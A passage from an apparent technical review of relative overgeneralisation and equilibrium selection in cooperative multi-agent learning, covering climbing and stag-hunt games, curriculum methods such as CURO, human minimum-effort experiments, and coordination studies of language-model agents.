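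With two agents, the single pairwise table holds the entire game, so the averaging problem disappears, but it can remain with three. An example is the earlier three-agent game, which pays 10 if all choose a, −30 if exactly two do, 0 if one does, and 5 if nobody does. The best pairwise fit to uniform data gives these outcomes values of about −1.9, −18.1, −11.9 and 16.9, so the agents all choose b and earn 5. (This calculation is not from the literature.) Böhmer and colleagues note that the method can be extended to payoffs for larger groups, but the number of possible groups then grows quickly.

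Zhu and colleagues mention another approach, in which agents act in sequence. If agent 2 in the climbing game sees agent 1's choice before choosing, it can learn the best reply to each action: a to a, b to b and c to c. Agent 1's actions then become worth 11, 7 and 5, so it chooses a. Knowing the partner's actual choice removes the problem here because neither agent has to average over the other's possible replies or choices. However, the agents must communicate or observe one another when they act, which decentralised execution is meant to make unnecessary.

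### Assuming a cooperative partner, or removing the penalty first

*Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht, 2022) describes a method that changes how each agent assumes its partners will behave during training. A central critic estimates the value of joint actions, and each agent updates its policy as if the others would respond to its action in the way that is best for that agent. This assumption suits "no-conflict" games, in which all agents have the same favourite outcomes even if their rewards differ elsewhere.

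Christianos and colleagues give the example of a two-action game in which each agent earns 4 if both play A and 2 if both play B. If they differ, the one playing B earns 3 and the other nothing. Against a random partner, A is worth 2 and B is worth 2.5, so ordinary policy gradients favour B. The method instead values each action as if the partner will make the best possible reply, so A is worth 4 and B only 3, regardless of what the partner actually does. Christianos and colleagues report that it found the best equilibrium in all 21 distinct two-by-two no-conflict games and in three larger ones. It was also the only one of eight methods to solve all three of their more complex tasks. However, the number of joint actions to search for the best reply grows exponentially with the number of agents. A version that approximates this search with a coordination graph came second in the tests.

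Sheng and colleagues give a more general condition that fits this approach. They prove that agents can avoid relative overgeneralisation if, by the end of training, each agent's model of its partners matches the partners' best joint behaviour, and if its expectations match what the partners do when they act.

CURO, the curriculum method of Shi and Liu, leaves the learning algorithm alone and makes the task easier at first. The agents train on a version with a smaller penalty for failed coordination, or none, and then move to the real task. In the game that pays 8, −12 or 0, removing the penalties raises a's average against a random partner to 2.67, while b and c are worth 0. Both agents learn to play a. When the penalties return, a remains the better choice as long as the partner plays it more than 37.5 per cent of the time, and a partner that has settled on a and explores with ε = 0.1 plays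 it 93 per cent of the time. (These figures do not come from the paper.)

Starting from the earlier policy was not always enough, because a burst of penalties could still drive the agents away from it. For methods that learn from stored experience, Shi and Liu therefore carry over the stored records as well as the learned values. The old records contain many successful joint actions, and new experience replaces them only gradually. Their rewards include smaller penalties or none, so the agents in effect remain lenient for a while. The method needs a penalty that the designer can identify and reduce, so it would not help in Wei and Luke's game, which has none.

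### Catching prey together

Researchers usually compare these methods on a grid where predators hunt prey. At least two predators must act at once to capture prey, and a predator that tries alone incurs a penalty for the team. Son and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a joint capture and tested penalties of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. At 0.5, VDN, QMIX and QTRAN all learned to hunt. With four predators and a penalty of 1 or more, the VDN and QMIX agents learned to run away from the prey. At a penalty of 1.5, the basic version of QTRAN never earned a positive reward, though a variant with a stricter training condition kept improving over 10 million steps.

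Later tests used larger groups and gave a reward of 10 for a capture and a penalty of 2 for a lone attempt. With these values, when two predators stand beside the same prey, attempting a capture is worthwhile for one if the other attempts it more than one time in seven. But early in training the partner is usually elsewhere on the grid, so a predator that tries to capture prey mostly receives penalties.

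| Task | Methods that failed | Methods that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 8 predators, two needed per capture (Rashid and colleagues) | QMIX, QPLEX, MADDPG | Weighted QMIX; QTRAN, more slowly |
| 8 predators, 8 prey, two needed per capture (Shi and Liu) | QMIX, QPLEX | Weighted QMIX, CURO |
| 16 predators, 16 prey, three needed per capture (Shi and Liu) | QMIX, QPLEX, weighted QMIX | CURO |

Shi and Liu applied CURO to QMIX, which had failed on its own, and ran each method five times. Their result with 16 predators suggests that exploration had become the main obstacle. The chance that a second and a third predator both attack at the right moment is much smaller than the chance that one does, and a method cannot give more weight to successes that hardly ever occur in training.

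Complete information did not guarantee success either. In *Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a single central policy received the observations of all eight predators. Without a penalty, it performed about as well as separate policies. With one, it failed to learn to hunt properly, while a method that learned which agents should attend to one another succeeded. The paper attributes this failure to the size of the combined observations and the crude way the central policy joined them. This difficulty of learning from large inputs can look the same as relative overgeneralisation if one measures only the number of captures.

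### What the StarCraft results show

The best-known evidence against this concern comes from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of battles in which each unit on one side is a separate agent. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found in 2020 that independent PPO, in which each agent improves its own policy in small steps and estimates only its own values, did as well as or better than leading methods with joint value functions.

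The standard battles, however, are a weak test of relative overgeneralisation. The team earns rewards for damaging and killing enemies but receives no penalty when its own units are damaged or killed. A unit that attacks without support therefore brings no immediate penalty, unlike a predator that attacks alone. Shi and Liu, following earlier work by Gupta and others, conclude that the default reward does not produce the problem. When they penalised the team's own losses as heavily as they rewarded enemy losses, QMIX and QPLEX learned nothing useful on any of four maps. Weighted QMIX won every battle on one map and failed on the other three. CURO won nearly all battles on all four. Its agents first trained without the penalty and kept winning after it was introduced, so the difficulty seems to be learning to play well under the new reward rather than continuing to play well.

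Some related problems may still arise in the default battles. When Rashid and colleagues extended the period of heavy exploration from 50,000 to 1 million steps, QMIX did much worse than weighted QMIX on two of the easier maps. They attribute this to QMIX being trained to fit the values of many poor joint actions, which is consistent with the calculations above. On another map, *corridor*, the ranking was reversed, and only QMIX with long exploration won any battles. Changing the design of weighted QMIX's joint network improved its results there considerably, so some differences between these methods reflect network design more than how they handle coordination.

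Independent PPO's success on the default maps thus does not show how well it would perform with the penalties. Shi and Liu tested two related multi-agent policy gradient methods, HAPPO and HATRPO, which also limit the size of each update, on simulated robots whose body parts are separate agents. They multiplied the penalty for moving backwards by 30 or 100. HATRPO performed clearly worse with the larger penalties, and starting with a smaller penalty improved its performance on all four robots. HAPPO was less affected, and starting with a smaller penalty made no difference to it on one of the robots. Small policy steps may therefore reduce the problem in some tasks, but they do not reliably prevent it.

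Amato notes that newer centralised training methods often outperform QTRAN. Zhu and colleagues nonetheless returned to independent learners in 2024, partly because collecting data from every drone in a swarm may be impractical when networks are slow or fail.

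## When the cautious equilibrium is the right one

An agent controls only its own action, so if its partners are unreliable, a safer action may earn it more. When it does, the agent is right to prefer it, even though optimistic and lenient learning rules are based on the assumption that a team has made an error if it misses the highest payoff.

### The stag hunt

In the standard example from game theory, two hunters each decide whether to hunt stag or hare without knowing the other's choice. Catching a stag takes both of them, but either can catch a hare alone. Each cell lists hunter 1's reward first.

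| Stag hunt | Hunter 2 hunts stag | Hunter 2 hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunter 1 hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunter 1 hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both (stag, stag) and (hare, hare) are Nash equilibria, and both hunters prefer (stag, stag). If hunter 2 hunts stag with probability p, stag is worth 4p to hunter 1 and hare is worth 3. Stag is therefore the better choice for hunter 1 only if hunter 2 hunts it more than three quarters of the time. At 70 per cent, stag averages 2.8, so hare is better.

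In their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten distinguished two ways of ranking equilibria. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if every player earns more in it than in the alternative, as is true of (stag, stag). Risk dominance depends on what each player would lose by being the only one to leave an equilibrium. A hunter who leaves (stag, stag) loses 1, while one who leaves (hare, hare) loses 3. Harsanyi and Selten multiply the two players' losses, which gives 1 for (stag, stag) and 9 for (hare, hare), so (hare, hare) is risk-dominant. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant action is the one that does better against a partner who plays each action half the time. Here stag averages 2 and hare 3.

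When payoff dominance and risk dominance disagreed, Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance, since rational players should be able to trust one another to choose the equilibrium they all prefer. Harsanyi later dropped this priority and relied on risk dominance. Independent Q-learners have no such trust. If two learners start by choosing at random, their estimates approach 2 for stag and 3 for hare, and they settle on hare.

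### How rare mistakes select an equilibrium

Two papers from 1993 based risk dominance on learning instead of reasoning. Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob studied a finite group whose members play the same game repeatedly. Players move towards the best reply to the group's current play, but each occasionally picks an action at random. Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, gave players even less information. Different people play in each round, replying to an incomplete record of past play and sometimes making mistakes.

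Such a group would stay in whichever equilibrium it reached first if its members made no mistakes, but mistakes occasionally move it from one to the other. As the probability of a mistake approaches zero, the group spends almost all its time in one equilibrium, which is called stochastically stable. In two-by-two coordination games, this is the risk-dominant equilibrium.

To see why, suppose 20 hunters each play against all the others, everyone moves to the best reply at the same time, and each takes the wrong action with probability 0.05. (The figures in this example and its variations below do not come from the papers.) If all are hunting stag, five simultaneous mistakes are enough to send the whole group to hare, which happens about once in 390 rounds. If all are hunting hare, it takes 16 simultaneous mistakes to bring them back to stag, which happens about once in 170 million billion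 rounds.

The result does not establish how soon the group will switch. With a mistake probability of 0.01, the 20 hunters would abandon stag only about once in 730,000 rounds. With 100 hunters and a probability of 0.05, they would do so about once in 55 billion rounds. A large group that has learned to hunt stag could therefore continue for any practical length of time, even though hare is the stochastically stable choice.

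The switch can be much faster if players meet only their neighbours. Suppose 100 hunters stand in a circle and each plays only with the two beside them. A hunter with one neighbour playing stag and the other playing hare averages 2 from stag and 3 from hare, so two adjacent hunters choosing hare by mistake are enough for it to spread around the entire circle. At a mistake probability of 0.05, this happens in about one round in five. *Building Stable Conventions* reports that everyone playing the risk-dominant action is stochastically stable on any interaction network, provided that players choose best replies and all mistakes are equally likely.

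The requirement that all mistakes are equally likely is important. If the 20 hunters each made mistakes with probability ε while hunting hare but only ε⁴ while hunting stag, the five mistakes needed to leave stag would have a probability of order ε²⁰, and the 16 needed to leave hare would have a probability of order ε¹⁶. Leaving stag would be less likely than leaving hare, so stag would now be stable. Economists have shown that either equilibrium can be selected with suitable mistake rates.

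Some mistakes may be more likely than others in practice. A hunter who wrongly chooses hare at (stag, stag) loses 1 point, while one who wrongly chooses stag at (hare, hare) loses 3. Under Boltzmann exploration with a temperature of 1, an agent that knew these payoffs would make the first mistake 27 per cent of the time and the second 5 per cent of the time. This makes stag even easier to leave. However, some models in which players can communicate, or move away and choose whom they play with, lead to the payoff-dominant equilibrium, (stag, stag), instead.

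### How close the parallel is

Relative overgeneralisation and risk dominance both favour an action that does well against a partner who often does something else. Hunter 1 needs a partner who hunts stag 75 per cent of the time, much as agent 1 in the climbing game needs one who plays action a more than 61 per cent of the time. But noise has a different effect in each case. In the 1993 models, mistakes are rare but never stop, and the long-run result does not depend on where the group starts, whereas Q-learners usually stop exploring, so they often remain wherever their early averages led them.

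The stag hunt also needs only two actions, whereas two agents with a common payoff and two actions each cannot both be misled by a random partner. The difference comes from the mismatched cells, where the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 3. For both hunters, a mismatch is therefore bad when playing stag but harmless when playing hare. With a common payoff, the mismatched cells cancel out, as in the earlier proof.

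If the hunters divided the catch equally, each would earn 1.5 from a mismatch, and the other rewards would not change. Against a random partner, stag would average 2.75 and hare 2.25. Stag would then be risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant, and it would be the better choice if the partner hunted stag more than 37.5 per cent of the time. This calculation, too, is not from the literature.

The 1993 results for two-by-two games do not extend directly to the climbing game. A later generalisation covers larger games that have an equilibrium in which each player's action is the best reply whenever the partner plays its equilibrium action at least half the time. Neither (a, a) nor (b, b) meets this condition, because against a partner who plays a and b half the time each, agent 1 averages −9.5 from a, −11.5 from b and 0 from c.

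### Robustness as a defence

Wiegand himself suggested that relative overgeneralisation might be useful. He concluded in his thesis that cooperative coevolution is poorly suited to finding the single best combination of parts, but argued that someone designing a team of robots may not want that combination. A servo motor might fail, for example, so that one robot no longer behaves as its teammates expect. On a narrow peak, the team can lose most of its reward when one partner's behaviour changes even slightly, whereas it loses much less on a broad, lower peak. Wiegand therefore described these algorithms as optimisers of robustness, though he admitted that it was not yet clear what this meant for real problems.

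Wiegand and Potter developed this defence in *Robustness in Cooperative Coevolution* (2006). In their experience, coevolutionary algorithms did quite well at multi-agent learning despite being weak optimisers. They proposed that this was partly because the algorithms find good, though not necessarily optimal, behaviour that still works when teammates change. They defined robustness formally, used a theoretical model to examine which features of a problem attract the populations, and supported the idea with a simple experiment. They described the results as first steps, so the paper is better evidence that coevolution can favour robust behaviour than that such behaviour suits any particular application.

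However, the variation that makes the agents cautious may largely disappear once their partners have learned and stopped exploring. Two agents that settled on (b, b) in the climbing game would then keep earning 7 instead of 11 because of penalties that neither partner would still cause.

The convergence proof for lenient versions showed that coevolution need not make agents cautious. A designer can therefore choose how cautious the agents should be, but needs to know what they will face.

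### Comparing policies under the conditions of use

One way to decide is to compare joint policies under the partner variation expected in use, not the variation that occurred in training. The designer first estimates how partners are likely to depart from their intended actions, for instance because of broken parts, poor sensors or a replaced teammate. Each candidate policy then runs under these conditions without further learning, and the one with the highest average reward wins. The candidates should include the best joint policy that the designer knows, even if the agents never learned it. (This test and the figures below are a proposal, not an established method.)

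The climbing game has only nine joint actions, so all of them can be compared exactly. The table assumes that both agents depart from their intended actions independently and with the same probability.

| What an agent does when it departs from its intended action | Best joint action when departures are rare | Probability at which another becomes better | Best joint action just above that probability |
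|---|---|---|---|
| Picks one of the three actions at random | (a, a) | 25% | (c, c) |
| Plays c | (a, a) | 31% | (b, c) |
| Plays b | (a, a) | 5% | (b, b) |

Caution can therefore be right, but how much noise justifies it depends on which action agents play when they fail. If they play b, the team receives the penalty of −30 whenever the partner plays a, so even a 5 per cent failure rate makes (a, a) a poor choice. If they play c, the team receives 0, and (a, a) remains best up to a much higher failure rate.

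The case for (b, b), the equilibrium that learners most often reach, is weak if departures from the intended action are random. Playing (a, a) then earns more on average at every probability of a random choice below 100 per cent, where the intended action no longer matters. At 10 per cent, (a, a) averages 7.7, as calculated earlier, and (b, b) averages 4.4. Learners that end at (b, b) therefore give up reward without gaining any useful robustness.

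The average payoff may not be the right measure if a single bad outcome is unacceptable. A designer who cannot tolerate −30 even once would prefer (c, c), because the payoff never falls below 0 when one agent departs from it. The comparison is also harder if agents keep learning after deployment, as some do, because they continue to explore and a brief failure may change what their partners do next.

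### People in minimum-effort games

Human players also become cautious when they are unsure what others will do. In the experiments that van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, reported, groups of 14 to 16 people played a "minimum-effort" game. Everyone chose a whole number from 1 to 7 without knowing the others' choices. Each player's payment in dollars was

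0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest number chosen in the group) − 0.10 × (own number).

If all chose 7, each earned $1.30, and if all chose 1, each earned $0.70. A player who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned only $0.10. Everyone choosing the same number is an equilibrium, because a player who switches to a higher number earns less and one who switches to a lower number reduces the minimum.

In the first round, 31 per cent of players chose 7 and only 2 per cent chose 1. Within a few rounds the lowest choice had fallen to 1 in all seven groups, and by the tenth round 72 per cent of players were choosing 1. Pairs who played together repeatedly did much better, and most reached 7.

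Group size matters because a single low choice lowers the minimum. Suppose players choose only between 7 and 1. Choosing 7 earns at least as much on average as choosing 1 only if the probability that all the others choose 7 is at least one half. A single partner must therefore choose 7 at least half the time, while in a group of 15 each of the 14 others must choose it at least about 95 per cent of the time. (This calculation and the one on copying below are not from the experiments.) Most people in the large groups therefore had good reason to lower their number, even though the group as a whole lost money.

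Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, explained the pattern by adaptation under strategic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what other players will do. He argued that ideas from evolutionary game theory fit the pattern closely, while traditional refinements of Nash equilibrium do not explain it. Copying successful players, for example, would lower a group's choices. If everyone chooses 7 and one player drops to 6, that player earns $1.20 and the others earn $1.10. The player who dropped earns less than before but more than anyone else, so players who copy the highest earner will also choose 6.

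Temporarily removing the cost of effort did not solve the problem. When van Huyck and colleagues stopped charging players for choosing higher numbers, nearly everyone came to choose 7. Once the charge returned, the groups fell back to 1. Shi and Liu's agents, by contrast, kept their good joint behaviour after the penalties returned. One likely reason is that a few low choices were enough to break coordination in the large human groups.

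Later experiments changed the outcome by giving players better reason to expect high choices from others. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1993) auctioned nine places in a related game to 18 people. Payoffs depended on the median choice instead of the minimum, so a single low choice lowered them less. Bidders pushed the price so high that they could recover it only in the best equilibrium, and the winners then played that equilibrium. Because winners had to pay the price, a high bid was a sign that the bidder expected high choices from the others.

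Cheaper signals can also help. In stag-hunt experiments where one player first sent a written message about their intended choice, most pairs reached the payoff-dominant equilibrium, even when the risk of hunting stag alone was high. Without messages, pairs generally settled on the risk-dominant equilibrium. In another experiment, players could pay to reveal the action they had already chosen. Half of the groups escaped a poor equilibrium when revealing was cheap, but none did when it was expensive.

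People may also be cautious for a reason that doesn't apply to the Q-learners. Bruttel, Bulutay and colleagues describe laboratory evidence that many people will give up some expected payoff to avoid strategic uncertainty. A plain Q-learner would choose stag as soon as its estimate for stag rose above 3, but a person with the same estimates might still choose hare.

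## Whether language-model agents that adapt in context fail in the same way

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers make it an agent by describing a situation in its input text, or prompt, and carrying out the action it names in reply. The weights set during training usually stay fixed while the agent works, but its behaviour can still change from round to round because the prompt grows to include earlier actions and their results. This is called in-context adaptation. In the climbing game, two such agents could each read a list of their own past actions and rewards before choosing again, and would then have the same information as a pair of independent Q-learners.

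Nobody seems to have run that experiment. A search of recent preprints found no study in which language models played the climbing or penalty game while seeing only their own rewards, though a search limited to preprints can miss work. There is evidence, however, on the separate conditions that relative overgeneralisation requires:

1. The agent infers what an action is worth from its own record of rewards.
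2. It weighs bad outcomes about as heavily as an average does.
3. It tries different actions while its partner does the same.
4. It does not already know which joint action is best.

A plain Q-learner meets all four conditions by design, but a language model may not. Depending on which condition it doesn't meet, it may avoid relative overgeneralisation or fail for a different reason.

### Whether models explore

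The simplest test of exploration is the multi-armed bandit, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, or arms, without knowing their average rewards. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on this problem. In the main version, one of five arms gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and the others did so with probability 0.4. With the most basic prompt, GPT-4 permanently stopped choosing the best arm in more than 60 per cent of 20 runs, each 500 rounds long. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this a suffix failure. In some other set-ups, the models instead spread their choices almost evenly across the arms and never narrowed them down.

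Only one combination of model and prompt explored well. GPT-4 succeeded across 40 runs of 200 rounds each when the prompt included a hint to explore, an instruction to reason step by step, and each arm's number of plays and average reward in place of the raw history. The same prompt failed without the averages.

In the climbing game, this remedy could do harm. After a period of random play, the summary would rank c first and a last for agent 1. It would thus build the averaging that causes relative overgeneralisation into the prompt, and it would omit the one fact that could prevent it, that a sometimes yields 11.

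The models in that study are now old, but later work found related weaknesses. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) reports that models often committed early to inferior arms unless explicitly prompted to explore. Training on bandit problems did not fully fix this. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), trained models lost less reward overall than the original model but abandoned the best arm more often. In a given run of 300 rounds, they tended to choose it either almost always or almost never. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) cites 2025 experiments in which models that reason before answering behaved more like people in simple bandits, but still had trouble directing their exploration in more complex settings.

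Even a clear intention to explore may not help much. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92 per cent of their reasoning traces and acted on the intention. But the intention did not correlate with how novel or rare their choices were, and correlated only weakly with how much new ground they covered. The models also over-reacted to new data. If that carries over to the climbing game, a single penalty of −30 could drive a model away from action a, much as it did the Q-learner with a high learning rate in the earlier example.

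Early commitment would produce a different pattern of results from relative overgeneralisation. To illustrate with a calculation that does not come from the literature, suppose two agents in the climbing game each try their three actions once, in independent random orders, and then always play whichever action has the highest average. The first three rounds can pair their actions in six equally likely ways. In two of these, both agents try a in the same round, receive 11 and keep playing a. In the other four, they end at (c, c) twice, (b, b) once and (b, c) once.

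Such a pair finds the best joint action a third of the time, about twice as often as the plain Q-learners that Matignon and colleagues tested. When it fails, it does so because of an unlucky first trial. More trials would correct that, but with a partner who chooses at random, they only reinforce a Q-learner's low estimate of action a. A study that only counted failures could easily confuse the two kinds of failure.

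### How models weigh their rewards

*Reward Is Enough* (2025) argues that language models can do reinforcement learning in context, meaning that their choices improve as the record of rewards grows, without any change to their weights. It bases part of this argument on earlier experiments in which other models improved on bandit problems whose best arms were the opposite of those they had trained on, so memorised answers would have led them to the wrong arms.

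However, a model that learns from rewards does not necessarily average them. *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on three learning tasks from cognitive psychology. The models learned more from better-than-expected outcomes than from worse-than-expected ones. Hysteretic learners are designed to do the same, so the asymmetry might protect a model in the climbing game.

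By the earlier calculation, agent 2 prefers action a during random play only if the asymmetry is large enough that it lowers its estimates less than one seventh as fast as it raises them. The asymmetry also depends on how the task is framed. Schubert and colleagues found that it disappeared when the task did not imply that the model was making the choices, and reversed when the model was shown the reward an unchosen action would have given.

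Access to the raw history gives a language model another advantage. A Q-learner keeps only one number per action, so the reward of 11 it once received from action a is lost in an average. A language model can still find that reward in the history and could act on it as an optimistic learner would.

A language model should disregard low rewards for action a only if they were caused by a partner's exploration rather than by chance. The rewards alone do not identify the cause, as in the partly random climbing game, so the model's choice may depend on whether the prompt mentions a partner. Standard bandit studies cannot test this because they have no partner. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also used only rewards of 0 or 1, with no penalty comparable to the climbing game's −30.

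### When the agents can see the payoffs

Language models have played both the climbing game and the penalty game, but with far more information than an independent learner has. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o4-mini write each agent's policy as a short computer program. The method holds one agent's program fixed and gives it to the model, which writes a program for the other agent. It then runs the two programs together, returns the results to the model for revision, and swaps the roles. Finally, it keeps the best pair of programs found.

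In the climbing game, the agents' combined reward immediately settled at 22, or 11 each. In the penalty game, they reached an optimal equilibrium within a single update. The model received both agents' actions and rewards, so these agents were joint-action learners that could also read their partner's code.

Replying well to the partner's program cannot fully explain this success. If one program always plays b, the best reply is b, and the pair stays at (b, b). The programs must have favoured action a almost from the start. The model may have worked out which cell was best, or it may have learned about the climbing game in training, because researchers have written about it since 1998. On a grid-world task in which two agents had to collect food together, the same method gave unstable average results, although some runs came close to the best known score.

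Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, came closer to hiding the payoffs. Two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, played five repeated games for at least 200 rounds, with 20 runs of each game. In one experiment, the prompt left out the payoff table. Each agent saw only its own reward, with random noise added, but it also saw all of its partner's actions. The prompt also described a cooperative strategy and asked the agent to expect its partner to follow it.

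Kang compared three agents. The first simply named an action, and the second predicted its partner's next move before choosing. The third guessed its partner's strategy and its own payoffs, then simulated the outcome of each option. The payoff tables it considered included the true one. In rounds 190 to 200, the third agent's games followed the cooperative strategy 73 to 79 per cent of the time when payoffs were hidden, compared with at least 99.5 per cent when it knew them. With hidden payoffs, the first two agents did not exceed 15 per cent in any game.

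Conflicting interests are the main obstacle in Kang's games, which include the prisoner's dilemma and a game between a buyer and a seller who may supply poor goods, so the games provide little evidence about relative overgeneralisation. Kang also proves that agents which learn to predict one another and reply well will come close to a Nash equilibrium. In the climbing game, (b, b) would satisfy this theorem, as it satisfied Claus and Boutilier's, and would earn a perfect score on Kang's broader measure, which counts any equilibrium as a success.

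The same limit applies to agents that work out what kind of partner they have. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained sequence models, the class of network that includes language models, against a wide variety of partners. The trained models adapted to a new partner within an episode and chose good replies to it. These agents were self-interested, so the difficulty was again conflicting interests. In the climbing game, good replies would again keep a pair at (b, b) unless one agent led the other to a.

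### Stag hunts and minimum-effort games

Several studies from 2026 use games with a safe equilibrium and a better but riskier one. These games come closest structurally to relative overgeneralisation, but the prompts include the payoffs.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes two stag hunts for pairs of models. In the standard version, each player earns 4 if both hunt stag and 2 if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the hare hunter earns 3 and the stag hunter earns nothing. The riskier version adds 1 to every reward except the zero. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) has four players, who each earn 10 if all hunt stag. A player who hunts hare always earns 3. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), ten players each earn 20 if all hunt stag, while a player who hunts hare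 earns 12.

Two further studies use minimum-effort games like those van Huyck and colleagues gave to people. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), five players choose an effort from 0 to 5, and each earns three times the group's lowest effort minus twice their own effort. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026), ten players choose an effort from 0 to 10, and each earns twice the group's lowest effort minus their own effort.

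The table shows how often each partner must take the risky action for that action to be the better choice. The figures are not from the papers, and they assume that partners choose independently and that, in the minimum-effort games, everyone picks either the highest or the lowest effort.

| Game | Players | Required frequency for each partner |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, standard | 2 | 67% |
| Stag hunt, riskier version | 2 | 75% |
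| Stag hunt with one-word messages | 4 | 67% |
| Minimum effort, 0 to 5 | 5 | 90% |
| Minimum effort, 0 to 10 | 10 | 93% |
| Stag hunt needing all ten players | 10 | 94% |

A model that chooses hare in such a game may have interpreted the payoffs correctly but predicted that its partners might not choose stag. With ten players, slight uncertainty about the partners is enough to favour hare. Risk dominance describes this caution. A Q-learner in the climbing game makes a different error, because it never learns that a good joint action exists.

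The prompt's wording can also affect the choice. The prompt for the ten-player stag hunt adds that everyone earns "far more" by coordinating on stag than by hunting hare. The prompt for the ten-player minimum-effort game adds that players who choose high effort "lose out" if anyone chooses low effort. A difference between models' behaviour in these two games could come from these remarks as easily as from the payoffs.

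*Steering Emergent Behavior* also includes a game with a hidden reward. Agents can take a safe 10, or pay 8 to explore an option worth 24, and whatever one agent discovers benefits all. The value of exploring does not depend on another agent making a matching choice, so this game can reveal too little exploration but not relative overgeneralisation.

### Matching games and conflicts of interest

Much of the other work uses the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to meet but prefer different places. Suppose a player earns 10 for meeting at their favourite place, 7 for meeting at the other's, and nothing for failing to meet. Against a partner who chooses at random, going to the favourite place earns 5 on average and going to the other earns 3.5. Both players therefore start by going to their own favourite and earn nothing. Neither meeting place is better for both players, so there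 is no superior equilibrium that they could miss by averaging over their partner's choices, and the game can show only miscoordination and conflict, not relative overgeneralisation.

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had three versions of GPT play the Battle of the Sexes against one another and against simple fixed strategies. Across a wider set of games, the models had done poorly wherever players needed to coordinate. In the Battle of the Sexes, GPT-4 mostly chose its own preferred option when playing GPT-3.5. It also did badly with a partner that alternated between the two options, as people often do to share the benefit fairly. Asking a model to predict its partner's move before choosing improved coordination. This would help less in the climbing game if a pair were already at (b, b), because each agent would correctly predict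 b and play b again.

By contrast, Kang's pairs of Qwen agents met at one of the two meeting places in every run in rounds 190 to 200, even when payoffs were hidden. They had many rounds to settle, and their prompts described possible strategies, so the difference from GPT-4 does not reflect only progress between models.

*Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) describes a pure matching problem. Two Llama 3.3 agents played a repeated game with more than one optimal joint action, for 15 rounds in each of 30 runs. Every run started from a mismatch, because random first choices would have matched about half the time and pairs tended to keep matching once they had started. If both agents copy their partner's last action, they swap actions forever. An agent that expects its partner to repeat its last action can end the mismatch, but only if the partner does not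 expect the same of it. The agents see each other's choices and the optimal outcomes are equally good, so this is miscoordination in the narrow sense.

In Riedl's *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), a group of agents plays a guessing game in which their numbers must add up to a hidden target. The group learns only whether the total was too high or too low. If ten agents all react to "too high" by lowering their numbers by 5, the total falls by 50 and may overshoot the target, so it helps if some agents adjust while others hold still. Riedl used information theory to distinguish agents taking complementary roles like these from agents merely moving in step. The agents have to divide the adjustment among themselves, and many divisions are equally good because different combinations of numbers give the same total. The game has no safe, inferior equilibrium that would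 attract agents that average over their partners' actions.

### Shared training as a source of agreement

Two copies of one model share the same habits, unlike two Q-learners with random starting choices. People often solve matching problems by choosing whatever stands out, such as a famous landmark as a meeting place. The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices focal points. *For Your Eyes Only* (2026) tests whether instances of a model can coordinate when they are isolated from one another and have no shared history. The paper argues that any success probably reflects tendencies the instances acquired in training.

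Ashery and colleagues' *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) studied these tendencies in populations of agents that learn to use the same name. Agents meet in pairs, each chooses a name, and they earn more if the names match. Each agent's prompt records what both players chose in its earlier games. The populations reached a shared convention, but for some pairs of names it was the same one in every run. All 40 runs with the letters Q and M ended with M, and all 40 with X and Y ended with X. F beat J in only 24 of 40 runs. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 27 per cent of the time, so that pair gives little evidence of bias.

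All names gave the same reward in this game, so even a strong bias did not lower the agents' rewards. In the climbing game, a shared bias could make agents look better at learning than they are. If action a has the same label for both agents and the model favours that label, two copies will play (a, a) without having learned anything. If the labels differ, the same bias could lead them to play (a, b) and receive a penalty of −30.

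Sinishaw (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, asks which coordination problems copies of one model can solve without communicating or sharing memory. In one example, a Battle of the Sexes, both copies choose A and earn 3 and 2, whereas players who randomise according to the game's mixed equilibrium would average 1.2 each. Sinishaw also includes games in which the agents must take different roles, so a tendency to choose alike hurts them.

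Shared habits are less reliable between different models. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a failed episode between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 in which one agent adopted an arbitrary convention that the other did not share. Similar failures occurred in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards and give each other hints about them. Neither more capable models nor more reasoning reliably improved coordination.

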